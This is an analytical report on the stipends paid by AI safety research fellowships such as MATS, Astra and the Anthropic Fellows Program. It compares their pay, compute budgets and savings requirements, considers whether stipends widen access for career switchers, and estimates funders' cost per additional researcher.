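# Paying full-time stipends in AI safety fellowships to widen access to career switching

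## What the fellowships are and what they pay

An AI safety fellowship is a mentored, full-time research placement of a few months, which people take between an old career and a first job in AI safety. The field works on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether from systems that pursue goals nobody intended or from people who misuse them. Many fellows are career switchers, such as engineers, physicists or policy analysts, who have useful skills but no AI safety research to show an employer. The fellowship gives them a supervisor, a project and enough time to produce that research.

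The best-known programs also pay a stipend, a fixed payment for living costs during the program, usually without an employment contract. Part of the reasoning is that some capable people stay out of the field because they can't go months without a paycheck. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched its fellowship in 2024, it argued that mentorship and financial support would "expand the pool of researchers" working on safety. Whether the money does that depends first on the amount and what comes with it.

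### How a fellowship works

Three programs share the basic design. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs cohorts in Berkeley and London. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Constellation manages its applications and hosts its Berkeley fellows.

MATS applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to individual mentors' "streams" within them. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and each successful applicant gets one offer. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most have a weekly meeting with a research manager, whose job is to keep the project moving. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results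 at a closing symposium. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose from these and shape them, aiming for a public output such as a paper.

None of the three requires a previous job in AI safety, but Astra's strategy and governance stream is not only for career switchers. Constellation wants applicants to that stream to have engaged with AI safety already, and it accepts some people with several years of full-time work in the field, as well as mid-career professionals from policy, law or national security.

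All three programs are full-time, and MATS and Anthropic specify 40 hours a week. Anyone who also kept an ordinary full-time job would be working 80 hours a week, often with the job in a different city, since MATS and Astra strongly prefer fellows to attend in person. MATS lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week for a proportionally smaller stipend, but fellows who need a J-1 exchange visa can't use that option in the US. Anthropic's pilot was open to fellows who were also taking courses, provided they still worked the full 40 hours. Nearly all fellows therefore lose their old salary by the first day of the program and need the stipend to replace it.

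### Current terms

The table gives the terms for MATS's Winter 2027 cohort (January 19 to April 10), Astra's September 2026 to February 2027 cohort, and Anthropic cohorts from July 2026 onward. A compute budget covers the computing power and model access that a project needs, and fellows can't spend it on rent. In-kind support is whatever the program provides directly instead of paying cash.

| | MATS | Astra | Anthropic Fellows |
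|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 5 months | 4 months, possible extension |
| Advertised stipend | $1,600 a week | $8,400 a month | $3,850 a week |
| Stipend per week | $1,600 | about $1,940 | $3,850 |
| Stipend in total | $19,200 | $42,000 | about $66,700 |
| Compute budget | Up to $16,000 a month (technical tracks) or $8,000 (non-technical) | Up to $15,000 a month (empirical stream) | About $15,000 a month |
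| In-kind support | Housing, travel to and from the program, office, weekday lunch and dinner | Office, shared meals | Shared workspace |
| Visa terms | J-1 for the US; no visa support for London | J-1, or work permission under an F-1 student visa | No sponsorship; fellows need work authorization in the US, UK or Canada |

The Astra figures come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* offers the same stipend but lists a $2,000 budget for workshops and conferences instead of compute. Anthropic has separate weekly rates of £2,310 in the UK and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada, and its fellows also get access to benefits, which vary by country.

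In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic gives no separate stipend figure and refers applicants to its job posting for the latest number. That posting, which covers cohorts "starting in July 2026 and beyond", offers $3,850, so the January fellows will very likely get the same amount.

All these amounts are before tax. MATS regards its stipend as a private grant from a nonprofit to an individual, and warns that fellows may owe tax on it depending on where they are resident.

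### Why the headline figures mislead

MATS advertises $6,400 a month in its Winter 2027 announcement, which is four weeks at $1,600. A calendar month is slightly longer than four weeks, so MATS pays about $6,930 per calendar month. Astra's $8,400 presumably covers a calendar month. If so, Astra pays about $1,470 a month more than MATS, rather than the $2,000 difference between the advertised figures.

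Total stipends are a poor way to compare the fellowships' pay because the programs differ in length. Astra's $42,000 is more than double MATS's $19,200, but Astra lasts almost twice as long, so it pays only 21% more per week. Anthropic's weekly rate is roughly twice Astra's and 2.4 times MATS's.

MATS houses its fellows for free, while Constellation lists no housing among Astra's benefits. MATS doesn't put a cash value on its rooms or meals, so any estimate is partly a guess. If a room in Berkeley costs $1,500 to $2,500 a month and each of the ten weekday meals would cost a fellow $15 to $20, the room is worth about $350 to $575 a week and the food $150 to $200. That brings the MATS package to between about $2,100 and $2,375 a week. Astra also provides shared meals. If these come to ten a week and are valued at the same rate, Astra's package is worth around $2,090 to $2,140 a week, which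 is no longer more than MATS's.

If the meals are equal, MATS is the better deal for anyone who would otherwise pay more than about $1,470 a month for a room. That will include many people who move to Berkeley for the program, especially those still paying for a home elsewhere. A fellow who already has a lease nearby gets very little from the free room, so the cash figures are the right comparison for them. Anthropic stays well ahead either way. Counting MATS's room and board at the values above cuts the gap from $2,250 a week to roughly $1,500 to $1,750.

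A technical fellow at MATS can draw up to $16,000 a month in compute, two and a half times the stipend. An advertisement that lists the two amounts together makes the fellowship look much better paid than it is, because only the stipend is income.

The 12-week MATS program is often just the first stage. MATS funds extensions of 6 or 12 months, with a monthly stipend, housing and compute, and in recent cohorts it has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. In advertising its Summer 2026 program, MATS said that about 75% of fellows continue. Most fellows will therefore eventually receive a good deal more than the initial $19,200, but they can't count on an extension when deciding whether to quit a job.

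### How the levels moved

MATS and Anthropic have both raised their stipends. MATS offered $15,000 over 12 weeks for Summer 2026, or $1,250 a week. For the ten-week Autumn 2026 cohort it advertised $5,000 a month, which is also $1,250 a week if it again counted a month as four weeks. It raised the weekly rate by 28%, to $1,600, for Winter 2027. Directories have been slow to update. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) still listed the $1,250 rate for MATS in November.

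MATS's compute budgets roughly quadrupled over three cohorts, growing much faster than its stipends. Summer 2026 fellows had $12,000 for the whole program, or about $4,000 every four weeks. The autumn cohort had $8,000 a month, and technical fellows in Winter 2027 can have up to $16,000 a month. Most of the new money per technical fellow has gone into experiments rather than living costs.

Anthropic's pilot fellowship, announced in 2024 for 10 to 15 people starting in March 2025, offered $2,100 a week for six months. The weekly rate has since risen by 83%, but the program now lasts four months, so the total stipend has risen only from about $54,600 to about $66,700. Fellows also have to find their next job two months sooner. The monthly research budget rose from around $10,000 to around $15,000, which keeps the total at around $60,000.

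Other organizations now pay stipends too. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, compute support and desks at Constellation. The announcement did not state the stipend amount, leaving it to the application form. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, pays £15,000 plus food, office space and travel support, according to Larkin's listing. That is about £1,150 a week, half of what Anthropic pays its London fellows. Competition for the same applicants may explain some of the recent increases, but this is a guess.

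### Pay that matches seniority

MATS, Astra and Anthropic Fellows each advertise a flat rate within a given country, so a new graduate and a senior engineer there get the same amount, whatever they earned before. In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened two programs that work differently.

The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior grade at technology companies) who want to move into AI research. They don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last between six weeks and six months, and Anthropic offers "compensation that reflects seniority", equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $6,700 to $9,600 a week. The bottom of that range is over four times the MATS stipend. Residents are as much career switchers as most MATS fellows, and they also get mentoring and time for self-study, but they would give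 up more by coming.

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to people with a PhD or equivalent research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. The role is a fellowship mostly in name. Fellows work on a fixed-term contract through an employer of record, a firm that formally employs staff on another company's behalf, and much of their work is testing and improving Claude's reasoning in their own discipline. AI safety is one of several possible subjects. The pay is closer to a consultant's fee than to the living allowance AI safety fellowships provide, so it is not a good guide to what those fellowships pay.

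MATS has added its own senior program, the MATS Residency, which supports experienced researchers with "a substantial body of work" for 6 to 24 months. Larkin lists its pay as $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits.

A stipend that covers living costs helps people pay rent between jobs, while pay that matches seniority addresses the pay cut, which can deter even someone with plenty of savings. A funder should know which problem it is trying to solve, because the second costs several times as much per person. The Anthropic Fellows stipend has features of both. It is a flat rate open to people with no research record, but over a full year it would come to about $200,000, well above the bottom of MATS's range for experienced researchers. Although the fellowship lasts only four months, and a fellow with nothing lined up afterwards may need to live on the money for longer, it is hard to describe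 $3,850 a week as bare living costs.

### Part-time and unpaid programs

The older and cheaper way to try out AI safety research is in one's spare time. SPAR, which matches volunteers with research mentors, describes itself as a "virtual, part-time, volunteer research program". It is open to undergraduates and working professionals. Projects run for three months, and SPAR gave the typical commitment for its Spring 2026 round as 5 to 20 hours a week. In spring 2025 it told applicants that it did not pay mentees but was looking into funding.

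Some programs cover costs but pay no stipend. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment research, pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, but Larkin lists no stipend for it. Participants who owe rent at home have to cover it themselves or take leave from their current job.

A SPAR participant can keep a salary throughout but has less time for research. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, or 65 to 260 hours in total. A MATS fellow works 480 hours, an Anthropic fellow about 690 and an Astra fellow nearly 870, usually in the same building as a mentor and other fellows.

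## Whether a stipend lets in people without savings

Anyone who takes three months of unpaid training needs savings, a partner's income or parents who can help. Some people who would make good safety researchers have none of these, so they never apply to unpaid programs. A stipend that covers living costs should bring them into the applicant pool.

A stipend might not let in many people without savings. If most strong applicants come from well-paid engineering jobs, few of them may lack savings. For those who do, the stipend may be too small or end too soon, or another barrier, such as visa rules, may keep them out whatever the pay.

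### Fairness and the size of the pool

The access argument can support two claims. The first is that fairness requires giving equally able candidates the same chance of a place, whatever their parents earn. The second is that stipends bring the field more researchers, or a more varied group of them. Anthropic made the second claim in its 2024 launch announcement, adding that safe AI needs "a diversity of perspectives". A funder who only wants to reduce AI risk has no direct reason to care about fairness, so for them the access argument depends on the second claim.

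The claim that stipends widen the pool of talent is harder to establish because places are scarce. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the Summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) got offers. Mentors ranked another 63 people whom MATS could only put on a waitlist. If a stipend attracts another good applicant who takes a place, someone else loses it and the number of fellows stays the same. The field still gains if the new fellow is better than the person they displaced or knows something the others don't, or if the displaced person finds another way in. But with 63 acceptable people already on the waitlist, the gain from each extra applicant is probably modest.

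The most direct evidence on whether fellows need the money comes from a 2024 MATS survey. Of the alumni of the first four MATS programs, 72 responded (46% of the total), and 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. Most of the others presumably wanted at least some pay, but the survey doesn't separate those who couldn't have afforded to come without it from those who could have but wouldn't work for free. It also leaves out everyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low, the group that matters most here.

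### How much a fellow needs in the bank

The savings requirement is the money a person must already have to get from the last paycheck in the old job to the first in the new one. It depends on:

- E, monthly outgoings
- W, the monthly stipend after tax
- T, the length of the program in months
- g, the unpaid months before the program
- h, the unpaid months after it

The requirement is the larger of these two amounts, and never less than zero:

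- E × g
- E × (g + h) + T × (E − W)

E × g is what the fellow spends before the program starts. The longer expression is the total shortfall by the time the next job pays. Both are needed because a generous stipend can leave someone better off overall, but they still have to cover their expenses until the program starts.

Suppose someone spends $5,000 a month and receives a monthly stipend of $6,000 after tax, which is roughly what MATS pays if the tax rate is 13%. The program lasts three months, with one unpaid month before it and three after. They need $5,000 to cover the month before the program starts. The four unpaid months cost $20,000 in total, but they can save $3,000 during the program, so the whole transition costs them $17,000. Without a stipend, it would cost $35,000.

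On these numbers, the stipend halves the savings a person needs, which lets in people who have between $17,000 and $35,000. Someone with $5,000 still can't safely quit their job unless they can borrow or expect to find another one quickly.

The table varies the example. The stipend is $6,000 a month after tax throughout.

| Fellow | With stipend | Without stipend |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $17,000 | $35,000 |
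| Same person, five-month program | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Keeps paying rent at home and pays $2,000 a month for a second room during the program | $23,000 | $41,000 |
| Parent who spends $8,000 a month | $38,000 | $56,000 |
| Same parent, five-month program | $42,000 | $72,000 |

In a three-month program, a flat stipend reduces the savings everyone needs by $18,000. That is about half of what the single person would otherwise need, but only a third of what the parent would. The parent also loses $2,000 a month during the program, so a longer fellowship leaves them worse off, while the single person ends up slightly better off.

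If the program provides a room, as MATS does, the fellow with two rents needs $17,000 instead of $23,000. A fellow who can also stop paying $2,000 in rent at home needs only $11,000.

Most of the $17,000 goes on the job search after the program. The stipend alone covers that search only if W is at least E × (1 + h/T). With the same outgoings and a three-month search, that means $10,000 a month after tax in a three-month program, $8,750 in a four-month one and $8,000 in a five-month one. MATS pays much less than that. Astra pays $8,400 before tax, so it probably falls short too. Anthropic pays about $16,700 a month before tax, which would be enough even if a third went in tax. An Anthropic fellow with these outgoings needs only the $5,000 to reach the first day, which is an argument for setting stipends above living costs.

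### Ways to lower the requirement

A funded extension gives the fellow more months of pay and lets them look for a job while still being paid. If the extension pays the same $6,000, six more months cut the requirement from $17,000 to $11,000 and twelve cut it to $5,000, even if the fellow spends three unpaid months searching at the end.

Fellows can't count on an extension when they resign from their jobs. MATS accepts most of those who apply for one, but it requires a strong project and a mentor's endorsement, so a cautious applicant will still plan on needing $17,000. A program could promise two months' stipend to anyone who leaves without an extension or a job. In the example, that is worth $12,000, and the fellow would know about it before resigning.

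Paying early only helps fellows who would otherwise run out of money before their first payment, like the Anthropic fellow above. If that fellow is first paid at the end of the first month, they need $10,000 in savings rather than $5,000. If the program advances $5,000 when their old salary stops, they need no savings. The MATS-style fellow would still need $17,000 if paid a few weeks earlier, because they run out of money after the program. Early offers also help, because people can stay in their old jobs for longer. MATS sends its Winter 2027 offers in early to mid-November for a January 19 start, which gives most people time to work out their notice.

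Moving costs come due before the first stipend payment and raise both parts of the formula. MATS pays for travel and provides housing, so its fellows don't need a rental deposit. For the longer MATS Residency, Larkin lists up to $25,000 in relocation support. Booking fellows' flights for them is more useful than reimbursing them afterwards, since they would still have to find the money first if they were reimbursed.

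Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and lose it when they resign. If replacement cover costs $600 a month, seven months of it adds $4,200 to the expenses in the example. Anthropic's benefits may cover some of this, but MATS doesn't list health insurance among the support it provides.

Allowing fellows to work remotely can make the biggest difference. Someone who spends $3,000 a month in a cheaper city and receives the same $6,000 needs only $3,000 in savings. OpenAI allows remote work, and Anthropic accepts remote fellows within the US, UK and Canada. MATS decides case by case, mostly based on the mentor's preference, but discourages remote participation because it considers daily contact with other fellows a core part of the program. Fellows who save money by working remotely therefore probably get less out of it.

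### What pay doesn't fix

A stipend doesn't help people who can't legally take the place. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't sponsor visas, so it excludes anyone who can't get the right to work in the US, UK or Canada independently. MATS says it can probably move people with US visa problems to its London office, but without visa support there, that only helps people who can already work in the UK.

One answer to visa problems is to run programs in other countries. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a three-month program in Cape Town run by AI Safety South Africa. Its 10 fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, and about 1 in 100 applicants got in. A new location changes which nationalities have trouble getting visas, but one program with 10 places can't do much about the overall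 shortage.

A larger stipend can pay for childcare, but it can't make three months away from a small child or a sick parent acceptable. MATS is more open to remote work for people with family obligations. Its half-time option may suit some of them, but it halves the stipend while their rent stays the same.

People also do unpaid work before they apply. MATS advises applicants to build "visible evidence of your skills", get research experience and make connections in the field, and it expects them to already know the main arguments about AI risk. They can do some of this in the evenings, but that is harder with children or a second job. Someone who quits to prepare full-time for three months raises g from one to four and the savings they need from $17,000 to $32,000. That is nearly as much as the $35,000 they would need for an unpaid fellowship without that preparation.

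Preparation and connections seem to help applicants get into MATS. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organization had a 12.4% higher chance of being ranked by a mentor (presumably percentage points), the largest increase for any type of reference. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Most of that gap arises in the early stages, and it is much smaller among applicants who reach the final stage. Neither result proves that preparation causes success, because stronger candidates may be more likely to get good references and reapply. But people who need two attempts have to support themselves in between, and a stipend that starts on the first day of the program comes too late to help them do that.

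Applicants don't seem to need an earlier fellowship to get in. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, found that only 12.4% of fellows had previously completed another AI safety fellowship. The true figure is probably higher, since people are less likely to list junior programs. Another 11.1% did a fellowship afterwards. One commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the funding, which would make sense if a second stipend is the easiest way to pay for a longer job search.

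### Who applies and who gets in

The clearest sign that stipends let in people without savings would be more fellows from poorer families. No AI safety fellowship appears to have published figures on this. MATS's analyses of its applicant pool cover gender, race, education and student status, but not family income, savings or nationality. The LinkedIn analysis has no data on gender, ethnicity or income, and its author estimates that it covers only a third to a half of alumni.

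The best data are on gender. The percentages below come from the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, where "passing" means meeting the mentors' bar. MATS had to use a proxy for this in the first two cohorts.

| MATS cohort | Women among applicants | Women among those passing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 30% |
| 8 | 27% | 21% |
| 9 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 (Summer 2026) | 31% | 28% |

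The share of women among applicants rose in every cohort. The share among those who passed fluctuated without a trend, but only 12 to 30 women passed each time, so a few more or fewer would change it. Between 38% and 46% of applicants are missing from the gender figures.

Higher pay is unlikely to explain the rise. MATS reports a stipend of $4,800 a month in 2023, and the Summer 2026 stipend was $5,000 every four weeks, which is almost no change and a cut after inflation. Completed applications also grew from 878 in cohort 7 to 2,210 in cohort 10. Interest in AI safety seems a more likely cause of both trends than the stipend. The larger stipend for Winter 2027 is a better test of the effect of pay, although other things will have changed too.

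The race figures are of little use because MATS considers most of the groups too small to interpret, and much of the data for cohort 9 is missing.

The education figures in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* don't support its conclusion that the pool is slowly shifting toward people with fewer formal credentials. Between cohorts 6 and 9, the share of applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The doctoral share then fell to 8% in cohort 10, but that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, so the drop is probably a data problem. Education is a poor guide to savings anyway, since a new graduate may have rich parents and a postdoc may have spent ten years on a low salary.

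Some programs in other fields collect the missing information. A working group for the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches doctors to US hospital training posts, included childhood socioeconomic background in its questions for applicants, according to the NRMP's *Charting Outcomes Demographics Report* (2024). The Heising-Simons Foundation publishes data on its fellows' gender, race and "educational legacy", which the fellows provide voluntarily. AI safety fellowships could do the same cheaply. The most useful questions would be how many months of living costs applicants have saved and whether they would have applied without the stipend. Reviewers shouldn't see the answers, and programs should also ask people who start an application but don't finish it.

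### A targeted alternative

A general stipend only helps people who have heard of the program and think they have a chance. Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) runs a fellowship for Black researchers and professionals that tries to reach people outside the usual networks. In its original funding pitch, BASE argued for widening the pool to add variety, saying that existing safety teams share similar backgrounds and so risk making the same mistakes about which dangers matter. It also expected that many of its candidates would otherwise work on making AI more capable. BASE received over 400 expressions of interest within about two months of launching.

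BASE planned a 12-week program at 20 hours a week, with four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of mentored research. Fellows can keep a job during a program like this, so many need no savings. The budget included $144,000 in stipends for 30 fellows, which comes to $4,800 each, or $20 an hour.

In *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, BASE reports raising about $15,000 in 12 months, out of the $350,950 it had asked for. Its first cohort had 20 fellows, so even if BASE had spent everything on stipends, each would have received $750. For the second cohort, which runs remotely from September to December 2026, Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) lists mentorship, training and networking among the benefits, but no stipend. BASE has since asked for $50,000 for two technical courses with 40 participants, including $8,800 for participant stipends,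 or $220 each.

BASE is accessible to people without savings mainly because it is part-time and remote. Its fellows work about 240 hours, half as many as at MATS, and can keep their existing source of income. BASE hopes that at least 60% will go on to internships, jobs or fellowships such as MATS and Astra. Those who choose a full-time fellowship will then need the savings they didn't need for BASE.

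## What stipends cost funders and what they buy

A full-time fellowship costs far more than a part-time course like BASE's, and the stipend is often less than half of that cost. What a funder gets for the money depends mostly on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and that is the number programs know least about.

### The cost of one fellow

An Astra fellow in the empirical stream receives a $42,000 stipend over five months and can use about $75,000 of compute. The stipend is 36% of the total of about $117,000, which excludes staff and office space. An Anthropic fellow receives a stipend of about $66,700 and has around $60,000 for compute, so the stipend is 53% of the total of about $126,700.

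Constellation doesn't publish its other costs per fellow, so the last three lines of this table are rough guesses.

| Astra empirical fellow | Five months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $42,000 | $8,400 a month |
| Compute | Up to $75,000 | $15,000 a month |
| Office and shared meals | $7,500 | $1,500 a month |
| Research manager | $6,250 | $150,000 a year, shared by ten fellows |
| Selection | $1,750 | $100 per applicant, with 17.5 applicants per offer as at MATS |
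| Total | $132,500 | |

Fellowships also use mentors' time, which rarely appears in a budget. In MATS's Winter 2023-24 program, the median fellow got two hours a week of their mentor's time, and 95% of mentors said an extra fellow would take time away from their own projects. If a mentor's time is worth $250 an hour, two hours a week for five months comes to about $11,000 per fellow.

Compute is the largest and least certain expense. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that fellows had to justify their compute spending, and that most spent far less than the $12,000 then available. If Astra fellows use half of their compute budget, the stipend and compute together cost $79,500 rather than $117,000. A funder looking for savings should check what fellows spend on compute before cutting stipends.

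Manifund's *MATS Funding* reports that MATS told donors one more fellow cost $22,400 for Winter 2023-24 and $24,400 for Summer 2024. Kidd later quoted $35,000 for Summer 2025 and then, in *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, $40,800 for the 2026 programs. The total stipend rose from $12,000 to $15,000, which explains only about a sixth of the increase from $22,400 to $40,800.

For Summer 2026, the stipend and compute budget came to $27,000, leaving $13,800 of the $40,800 for everything else. Housing and weekday meals probably take $6,000 to $9,300 of that. The $40,800 estimate is already out of date for Winter 2027, because MATS has added $4,200 to the stipend and technical fellows can now use up to $48,000 of compute. A fellow who used all of it would cost about $81,000. These figures estimate the cost of adding one fellow, not the full average cost, which would also include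 a share of the salaries and other overheads that MATS pays anyway.

### Who pays

Nearly all of MATS's funding comes from one philanthropic source. The donations in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to $20.9 million in cash for 2025, and $20.0 million of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the closely linked Good Ventures Foundation. AI companies mostly give MATS access to their models. OpenAI's 2026 donation was worth about $120,000 and Google's 2025 donation about $100,000.

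The 2025 donations give a poor estimate of the cost per fellow. They come to over $100,000 for each of roughly 200 fellows, but some of the money pays for extensions, and MATS doesn't spend it all in the year it arrives. In 2024, MATS took in $6.3 million and spent $2.9 million, according to Impala's *MATS Research Inc*.

Grants for the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 cohorts give a better idea of the stipends' share of funding. Open Philanthropy gave MATS $3.38 million for the two cohorts and gave another $2.38 million to the charity that paid the stipends (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). If all of the second grant went on stipends, they made up 41% of the total. The share falls to 29% if the total includes a separate $2.32 million for the winter cohort's research expenses.

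Constellation also depends on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $3 million for its office in 2023 and $16.75 million in 2024 (*Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*). These grants also support workshops and a building that about 20 organizations use, so they can't be used to calculate a cost per fellow. Open Philanthropy paid for participants in the first Astra cohort separately, through a $617,000 grant (*AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship*).

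Anthropic pays for its own fellows, so they cost philanthropic funders nothing. The company says over 35% of past fellows later joined it full-time. At current terms, it spends about $360,000 on the fellowship per hire, before counting the value of the research.

### The cost of an additional career change

Cost per fellow is not the number a funder should care about most. Some fellows leave the field afterwards, and others would have entered it without the program. The better measure is:

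cost per additional career change = full cost per fellow ÷ (share in the field afterwards − share who would have entered anyway)

More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. With 80% and a cost of $117,000:

| Would have entered anyway | Additional career changes per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | $195,000 |
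| 50% | 30 | $390,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $1,170,000 |

The fuller estimate of $132,500 raises the first two costs to about $221,000 and $442,000. This increase matters much less than whether 20% or 50% would have entered anyway.

Programs report the share of fellows who work in the field afterwards, but they count it differently. Kidd's figure for MATS is also 80%, out of 446 past fellows, but it includes independent researchers living on grants. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing independent alignment research. A philanthropic funder may have to pay for another grant to support someone in the second group, so counting that person as a finished career change is generous. But a fellow who founds an organization can create jobs for several other people. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, according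 to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

Programs seldom estimate the share of fellows who would have entered AI safety anyway. MATS comes closest by asking fellows what they would have done that season without the program. In Winter 2023-24, 37% said they would most likely have done alignment research, usually without a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a tech company outside alignment. One fellow would have gone to Astra, in which case both programs could claim credit for the same career change. When MATS let Summer 2023 fellows choose several answers, 50% chose independent research and 41% chose working at a tech company.

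These answers cover a few months, so they don't settle who would have entered eventually. An engineer who stayed at a tech company that winter might have moved a year later, and an unpaid independent researcher might have run out of money and given up. (Bringing someone in a year early is worth something too, but the formula counts it as nothing.)

MATS could get a better estimate from its waitlist. A year from now, it could count how many of the 63 people waitlisted for Summer 2026 have AI safety jobs, which would show roughly what happens to similar people without the fellowship. The waitlisted applicants are probably slightly weaker than the fellows, and some will get into other programs, but the estimate would still be much better than a guess.

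### What a new researcher is worth

In 2024 a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, to value various things relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. After the blogger excluded 11 of the 61 responses, mostly for failing a comprehension check, the median respondent considered one such researcher as valuable as giving a good grantmaker $125,000. The blogger rounded this to $100,000 and warned that the answers varied widely.

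One commenter pointed out that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding a fellow to a MATS cohort. Another objected that the survey was about a typical graduate, while extra money pays for the marginal one, who is presumably worse. The same commenter added that someone also had to fund the dozens or hundreds of hours that most fellows had already spent reading or getting involved in the field.

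The first commenter replied that mentors use different criteria and rarely compete for the same people, so there is no single ranking of fellows. An extra place can also bring in a mentor whom MATS would otherwise have turned away. This is a fair reply, but it only shows that the marginal fellow may be nearly as good as the average one. It doesn't account for fellows who would have entered the field anyway.

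At the 2026 cost of $40,800, the ratio has fallen to about three, even using the full $125,000 valuation. MATS would break even on that valuation if a third of its extra fellows made career changes they wouldn't otherwise have made. Astra wouldn't break even at either $195,000 or $390,000. But the valuation is over two years old, and if funders now have more money and still can't find enough good people, they should be willing to pay more for each one.

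Asya Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that funders and job-seekers still underrate efforts to bring people into the field. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds such efforts and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The basic argument is that people can roughly double their impact by persuading one equally talented person to spend a career on AI risk. In the team's 2023 survey of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% named a program or organization the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers.

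That is decent evidence that such programs influence people, but weaker evidence for fellowship stipends. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, while only 2% named MATS, which was still small and new. The survey also left out people the programs did not influence. Bergal acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare this work with direct work on research or policy.

Commenters on the LessWrong version raised other doubts. One expected that about half of the people starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, which would make new researchers much less valuable. Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of starting. Others asked about the value of the work that recruits give up, for instance in public health, and whether some recruits end up speeding up AI development. Another commenter, however, expected a lot of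 new money from Anthropic donors, which would leave the field short of people to fund and strengthen the case for fellowships.

### Higher pay or more places

Each extra MATS fellow costs $40,800, so $4.08 million pays for 100. Doubling the $15,000 stipend raises the cost per fellow to $55,800 and cuts the number to 73. If the stipend matched Anthropic's weekly rate, the same money would pay for 57.

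Suppose 30 of the 100 fellows make a career change they wouldn't otherwise have made. A group of 73 better-paid fellows would match that number only if 41% of them made such a change, so higher pay would have to attract many people who would otherwise have stayed away.

Astra can raise stipends with a smaller cut in the number of fellows, because compute makes up so much of its budget. A 25% increase in the stipend adds $10,500, or 9%, to the $117,000 cost per fellow. The rate would only have to rise from 30% to about 33% to offset this.

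This trade-off exists only when money limits the number of places. If a program has run out of good mentors, a lower stipend saves money but doesn't add places. MATS was short of money in Winter 2023-24 and admitted fewer fellows than its mentors wanted. By the time Kidd gave the $40,800 figure, MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", though still raising money to expand.

### The MATS stipend cut

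For Winter 2023-24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, or from $1,600 to $1,200 for a 40-hour week. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* lists a total stipend of $12,000.

MATS wanted to fund more fellows, and its alumni had said they would have accepted lower stipends. The average respondent would have come for $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come unpaid. Some had savings or a job to return to. MATS calculated that $30 an hour would have satisfied 85% of respondents, though that figure leaves out anyone who stayed away because of the pay.

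| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend per week | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Fellows in the main program | 60 | 63 |
| Fellows as a share of applicants | 13% | 15% |
| Average likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9/10 | 9.2/10 |

Applications fell by 7%, then jumped to 1,220 for Summer 2024. Satisfaction rose slightly. The stipend cut did no obvious damage, but this is weak evidence because summer and winter programs suit different people, and growing interest in AI could have hidden a loss of applicants. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher, and there may have been others.

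MATS estimated that the stipend cut paid for about 18 more fellows, which looks too high. Saving $4,000 on each of 63 fellows comes to $252,000. An extra fellow would have cost about $26,400 at the old stipend, so the saving covers nine or ten. MATS may have counted other savings as well.

The Winter 2027 stipend of $1,600 a week matches what MATS paid before the cut, so it is still lower after inflation. MATS now gets nearly five times as many applicants as in Summer 2023 and doesn't need higher pay to fill its places.

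### Flat, means-tested and salary-scaled pay

A flat stipend pays many people more than they need. If 100 fellows get $15,000 each and 30 would have come unpaid, those 30 receive $450,000, enough to fund 11 more places.

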